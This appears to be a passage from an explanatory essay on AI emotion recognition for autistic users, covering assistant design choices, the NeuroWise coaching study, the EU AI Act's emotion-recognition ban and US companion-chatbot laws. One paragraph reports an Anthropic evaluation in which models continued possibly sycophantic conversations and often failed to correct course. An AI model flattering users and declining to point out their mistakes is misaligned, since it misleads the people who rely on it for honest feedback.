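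The assistant could go further and state its guess: "I've kept this brief because you seem stressed." This is more honest about why the reply changed, but some users would find it intrusive. Someone unsure of their own feelings might also accept a wrong label. A "Why?" link could show the guess only to users who want to see it.

Remembering corrections may help even more. Suppose the second user says, "I'm not upset, I just write short messages," and remembering this reduces the false alarms from 285 to 95. Asking would then be worth 0.43 points per alarm, and 0.11 even if the user recognised only half of their distress. The complaints about PAIR, the support companion that forgot users' corrections, suggest that people notice when an assistant forgets them.

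But users' corrections can be wrong too. A person who masks may say "I'm fine" out of habit, and a system that learned from every such answer would gradually stop detecting real distress. After a correction, an assistant could comment less often on the user's tone but still respond to any talk of suicide.

The wording of a question matters too. A user who can't answer "Are you distressed?" may know at once whether they want instructions one step at a time. It also helps to answer the original request first and ask only one short question, because some autistic users dislike extra exchanges.

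### Needs instead of diagnoses

A preference is more useful when it states a need. If a user says only "I'm autistic", the assistant has to guess what should change, and in Wohn and colleagues' audit the result was often advice to stay at home. An instruction such as "Tell me exactly what the task requires, and don't comment on my tone" leaves much less to guess. Similarly, in NDBench, explicit instructions reduced advice to mask, while a neurodivergent profile alone barely did.

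People who state their needs can also get help without revealing a diagnosis or having one. A tired parent and an autistic student might both ask for one step at a time, while one autistic user can ask for more detail and another for less. Users who want their autism taken into account can still mention it.

The method works only for needs that people know they have and can put into words. Needs also change. Someone may want short answers when overloaded but a full explanation the next morning, so a preference set for particular situations is better than one that always applies.

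Developers also have to make sure that an assistant doesn't become more sycophantic when a user prefers gentleness. Anthropic took real conversations with older models, some of which may have been sycophantic, and had newer models continue them. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive. A user could reasonably choose how bluntly an assistant disagrees, but the assistant should point out a dangerous mistake whatever the setting.

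### Do settings put the work on the user?

Critics can object that settings make more work for people who are already misunderstood. An autistic person who has spent years explaining themselves to teachers and managers would have to do the same for software. The users who most need a setting may be too exhausted to look for it or may not know it exists.

Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature for helping people in crisis, shows how serious this problem can be. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee reports that ChatGPT had never told her or several other users about the feature. A colleague then created a new account, and the sign-up didn't mention it either. When she asked the voice assistant about it, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest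 it to people who type about suicidal thoughts.

By then the user may no longer be able to choose calmly. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but said they might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, points out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which could make them reluctant to name a contact.

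The objection is strong against any assistant that relies on settings alone, but it doesn't favour silent guessing. Users whom an assistant misreads must notice the mistake, rephrase the message and perhaps pretend to be more cheerful next time, whereas a setting at least lets them explain once.

Good design can also reduce the effort of stating preferences. When a user first mentions a preference in a chat, the assistant could ask "Should I always do this?" and save the answer. It could start with defaults that most people can leave unchanged, such as answering the literal question and not commenting on mood. The director of a suicide prevention centre told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the crisis feature Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency.

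In focus groups held by Whiteside's organisation, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts said it would help to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. The participants already belonged to peer support groups, so they may have been more willing than others to involve someone else. Their answers still show that being asked in advance can feel helpful as well as burdensome.

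### Giving the other person some of the work

Even with good settings, the autistic user still has to do the explaining. Another approach is to help non-autistic people interpret autistic partners. NeuroWise, a coaching system by Tang and colleagues, is one of the few such tools with a controlled evaluation.

The evaluation used an invented scene in which Alex, an autistic partner played by GPT‑4o mini, expects pizza on Friday night, but the user arrives home with strong-smelling Thai food. NeuroWise classifies each message from the user, for example as validating or pressuring, and raises or lowers Alex's stress level, which the user sees as a bar from 0 to 100%. When stress rises sharply, NeuroWise explains what Alex may be experiencing and suggests how to respond, perhaps by offering options.

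The researchers randomly assigned 30 neurotypical adults, half to NeuroWise and half to the same conversation without the coaching. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7, including one that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules. Agreement fell by 0.63 points with NeuroWise and rose by 0.30 without it, a statistically significant difference. NeuroWise users also finished in a median of 8 turns, compared with 11 for the other group. The paper reports "37% fewer" turns, but those medians give a reduction of 27%.

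The rise in the comparison group suggests that practising a difficult conversation with a simulated autistic person, without any explanation, may make people more inclined to blame autistic people. But the groups were small, and participants who had just read the explanations could probably tell which answers the researchers hoped for. Alex's final stress didn't differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that the coaching left Alex calmer.

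In the experiment, the stress bar could not misread Alex, because Alex has no stress apart from the number the software calculates. Tang and colleagues found that the calculation agreed closely with two human raters (a correlation of 0.86), but this shows only that the software judged the messages as the raters did. With a real partner, the bar would be inferring an emotion and could be wrong, and a user might still trust it over what the partner said.

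The choice of GPT‑4o mini adds to the uncertainty because, in the simulated group project, this model portrayed autistic students as easily overwhelmed and grateful for help. No autistic people took part in the evaluation, and the researchers say involving them will be critical. They also suggest tools that help both people interpret each other, which would fit the double empathy problem better than coaching only one of them.

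*Interpreting Autistic Cues Is Difficult, a Teen Built an App* (Corbley, 2026) describes a 15-year-old who taught himself machine learning and built an app to interpret autistic communication, because technology for autistic children so often tries to change the child. According to the headline, the app is helping hundreds of families, but a family can find an interpretation convincing even when it is wrong. Researchers could check the app's interpretations by asking autistic people, in whatever form of communication each person prefers, whether it had understood them.

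## Who may read a person's emotions, and with whose consent?

People should normally control who learns what software has inferred about their feelings. Consent protects them poorly when their boss or teacher asks for it. The European Union bans most emotion recognition from faces, voices and bodies at work and in education, even with consent. Several American states require companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

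### One reading, five recipients

An accurate reading of a person's emotions can help or harm them, depending on who sees it and how they use it. Suppose a wristband detects that a woman's stress has risen sharply. If only she sees the result, she can take a walk or ignore it. A manager who sees it might lighten her workload or pass her over for promotion. Her college might give her more time in an exam or start to doubt that she can cope with the course. A carer might turn down the noise or cancel her evening out, and a shop might use the moment to sell her comforting products at full price.

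A person's power to refuse emotion reading depends on who is doing it, even when the inference is equally accurate. They can take off a wristband they bought themselves. If their manager hands out wristbands and all their colleagues agree to wear one, refusing may look like an admission of having something to hide. If a shop reads their emotions, they may never find out.

A wrong emotion reading matters more when someone else sees it. A worker can dismiss one on her own wearable device, but a manager who sees "angry" on a chart may believe it. The risk is greater for autistic workers if software misreads their faces or voices more often than other people's.

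### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data covers personal data that technical processing derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, walk or heartbeat. Unlike the definition in EU data protection law, it includes data that couldn't identify the person.

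The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain what qualifies as emotion recognition. Software recognises emotion if it concludes from a newsreader's smiles that the newsreader is happy, but not if it only counts the smiles. The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so a system that warns a drowsy driver falls outside the definition.

Article 5 of the Act bans the sale and use of AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban covers job applicants, contractors and volunteers. In other settings, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Most of the examples below come from the guidelines; the watch example comes from *Biometrics*, a Commission page of practical examples.

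| Who reads whom | Example | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employer reads staff | A call centre tracks its workers' anger by webcam and voice | Banned |
| Employer reads applicants | A company uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Banned |
| College reads students | Software infers how interested students are | Banned |
| Business reads customers | A call centre tracks its callers' anger | Allowed, but high-risk |
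| Device reads its owner | A watch infers mood and tells only the wearer | Allowed, but high-risk |

The ban can depend on who receives the result. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff if the personnel department never sees the results and they don't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. Someone may choose to use a language app that reads emotions, but a college is not allowed to require its students to use it.

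The Commission says that the workplace ban doesn't stop companies from inferring customers' emotions from their voices or typing rhythm to personalise advertisements. Separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation might apply, but only in cases that meet their conditions.

### What changed in 2026

Developers of high-risk systems will have to address problems such as bias, poor accuracy and lack of transparency. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. A model already on the market by the cut-off date is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The amendment also adds bans to Article 5, but these concern sexual images rather than emotions.

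One part of the amendment could help autistic users. It lets developers process sensitive data, which would include an autism diagnosis, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and can't do so with other data. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. A developer could therefore recruit autistic volunteers and measure whether its system misreads their emotions more often than other people's. For systems that aren't high-risk, the rule permits such tests but doesn't require them.

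According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if they don't. This duty took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Organisations don't have to explain the purpose, so a customer could learn that software is analysing her voice for emotion without learning whether the company wants to calm her down or sell her something.

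### Why typed words may fall outside the rules

The Commission's guidelines place sentiment analysis of written text outside the ban and analysis of keystrokes inside it, because only the latter uses biometric data. If an employee types "Fine. Just fix it." to an office assistant, the ban covers inferring irritation from how the employee strikes the keys, but not from the words.

The exemption for typed text rests partly on interpretation. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, but the ban doesn't use that term and refers more generally to AI systems that infer emotions. The Commission reads the biometric limit into the ban to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

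A practical argument for the Commission's reading is that a ban covering text could remove ordinary assistants from offices and schools, since almost any language model that answers a curt message may be inferring something about the writer's mood. But the Act justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education, which is the same whatever data is used to infer emotion. An employer who scans messages for resentment could learn much the same as one who analyses voices.

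Voice assistants are harder to classify. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that language-based AI companions aren't high-risk as such, but may become so if their developers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. Google's "affective dialog" setting, which adapts replies to a speaker's expression and tone, seems to fit that description. The classification is less clear for a model that responds to tone without producing an emotion label.

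An employer could therefore comply with the ban while using a typed assistant, but break it by switching on voice mode, even if no manager sees what the assistant infers. The closest example in the guidelines is a workplace digital assistant that measures anxiety from signs of stress. The Commission considers this unlawful unless stress would create a specific danger, for instance around heavy machinery.

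### The medical exception and what workers want

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. Neither exception lets an employer monitor general stress or detect burnout or depression. An employer with a permitted reason to use emotion recognition must first consider less intrusive methods, and may not reuse the data to judge performance.

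Help for autistic employees and students is one of the few medical uses that the Commission names. In a footnote, it suggests helping people understand their colleagues' emotions, which was also the idea behind Superpower Glass. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a wristband that warns an autistic employee of their own overload. The Commission's view of stress monitoring probably rules out an employer giving one to everybody, but a certified device that one employee uses as part of treatment might qualify. EU countries may pass stricter laws that forbid even medical uses at work.

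Some workers may find the ban overprotective. An autistic employee who can't tell when overload is coming might gladly let a supervisor be warned, and the ban could prevent that. But if employers could monitor volunteers, other employees might feel pressure to volunteer too. The autistic employee can still ask for a quieter desk without sharing pulse data with anyone.

We have only indirect evidence of what autistic workers would choose. Some participants in the GPT‑4 workplace-advice experiment valued privacy, but the researchers didn't ask them about emotion monitoring. The Commission warns that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work, so a device could cause some of the stress it measures.

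In a better study, researchers would describe the same device to autistic workers, workers with other disabilities and non-disabled workers, varying only who receives its alerts. They would also ask participants whether they would feel able to refuse. If participants accepted private alerts but rejected alerts to their managers, they would be objecting to the recipient more than to the inference.

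### Laws that require chatbots to notice suicidal distress

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it might cover a general assistant that remembers its users.

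An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

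New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state attorney general enforces it. The law's central duty is to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

New York defines an AI companion more narrowly. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, published by Public.Law, the system must remember past interactions, keep up a dialogue about personal matters, *and* ask emotion-based questions that the user didn't prompt. An assistant that never asks "Are you upset?" may therefore fall outside the law. This gives developers a perverse incentive to guess users' emotions silently instead of asking. However, a question about practical needs, such as "Shall I go one step at a time?", probably wouldn't count as emotion-based.

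Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts about a dozen with such laws by mid-2026. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Washington's also requires protocols to identify eating disorders (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). In September 2026 California's governor signed further bills to protect children online, which include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

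### Do the two sets of rules conflict?

A company can usually obey both the American and EU laws. The American laws concern what users express, and a chatbot can look for suicidal thoughts in typed words without using biometric data. New York's definition of emotion recognition includes analysis of text, unlike the EU's, but it doesn't forbid anything. Even a companion chatbot that analyzed a user's voice for signs of despair would generally be legal in the EU, though classified as high-risk.

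A conflict would most likely arise in a school. Suppose a company sells a voice companion in both New York and France that analyses tone as well as words to detect distress that students hide. A French school that gave it to students would need an exception to the ban. The school could argue that preventing suicide protects life, but the Commission has rejected systems that detect depression, which suggests that general screening of students' moods would not qualify. The company could avoid the problem by analysing only words in schools, but it might then miss some students in distress.

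EU and US rules give developers different incentives. In the EU, a developer can reduce its legal burden by inferring less from users' biometric data. An American operator has more to fear from missing a user's crisis, so it may want to collect more signals than the law requires.

Neither approach ensures that the inferences are right. From July 2027, California's operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many were unnecessary or how many people they missed. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the reports can include only the items the law lists, so they won't show whether a detector works as well for autistic users as for others.

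### A child whose parents consent

The parents of a seven-year-old autistic boy might want him to wear a wristband at school that alerts his teacher when he is becoming distressed.

The case for access is that he may not notice the distress until he can no longer control it. A break at the right moment could spare him a meltdown in front of his class. Parents already make medical decisions for children of this age, and waiting until he can give informed consent would leave him without help in the years when he might need it most.

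The case for refusal is that the boy's wristband reports his feelings to the teacher who also disciplines him. Other children can be nervous or cross without their teacher knowing. His parents may want him to be happier but judge the device by whether he is quieter.

In the EU, the school would need a medical or safety reason to infer the boy's emotions, even with his parents' consent, because the AI Act's ban has no exception for consent. But the Act doesn't cover personal use at home, and it doesn't require his parents to tell him what the wristband does.

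Parents' consent should be necessary, but the boy's response should count too. If he keeps pulling the wristband off, the adults should stop using it. They could also set it to vibrate to warn him first and let him decide whether to show his teacher a break card, although this would fail if he was too overwhelmed to respond.

### A non-speaking adult whose carer receives alerts

The carers of a 40-year-old woman who doesn't speak and lives in supported housing might want a sensor that alerts them when she seems distressed.

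A woman who can't say how she feels might be frightened or in pain for hours without anyone noticing, especially if staff change often and new carers don't know how she shows distress. Denying her an emotion-reading sensor because she can't sign a consent form would treat being unable to consent as a refusal, and could leave her distress unnoticed.

But she is an adult, and the other residents can keep a bad mood to themselves. A false alarm could end an outing she is enjoying. Staff might also pay less attention to her and more to their phones. She may well be able to decide for herself if staff ask in the way she normally communicates.

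Under the EU's rules, a device that infers pain from her pulse isn't an emotion recognition system, but one that infers fear from the same pulse is, and would count as high-risk. If the home used cameras instead, they could also capture the staff, and the Commission expects organisations that use emotion recognition systems in care to guard against screening their own employees.

Someone else should consent for her only if she can't decide even with support, and that person shouldn't be the carer whose work the sensor would make easier. An alert should prompt the carer to check on her, offer a break or turn down the music. The carer should need better evidence before ending an outing or giving medication. The home should also keep checking whether she tolerates the sensor, because accepting it in the first week doesn't mean she will accept it for years.

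### A bystander in front of assistive glasses

An autistic man at a party wears glasses that label the expression of a woman he has just met. She hasn't agreed to this and may not know it is happening.

He can point out that everyone else at the party is reading her face without permission. Asking each person first would mean revealing his disability to strangers all evening, and he might prefer to stay at home. A rule against reading bystanders could make the glasses useless in the situations he bought them for.

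She objects that a glance doesn't leave a copy. The glasses may send images of her face to a company without any sign that they are doing so. The software may also mislabel her emotion, perhaps more often if she is autistic too, and he might avoid her because his glasses displayed "angry".

Since his use is personal, the Act's duty to inform doesn't apply to him. If his employer supplied the glasses for work, the employer would have to inform the colleagues and customers he looked at. The maker would have its own duties once the high-risk rules take effect.

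His argument is persuasive for glasses that process the image on the device, delete it at once and show the guess only to him. It doesn't justify keeping an emotional history of everyone he meets, which no guest could compile by looking. A visible light would let her know the glasses are on without him having to explain why he wears them. If she asks him to switch them off for a private conversation, he should, although he may then need her to tell him how she feels.
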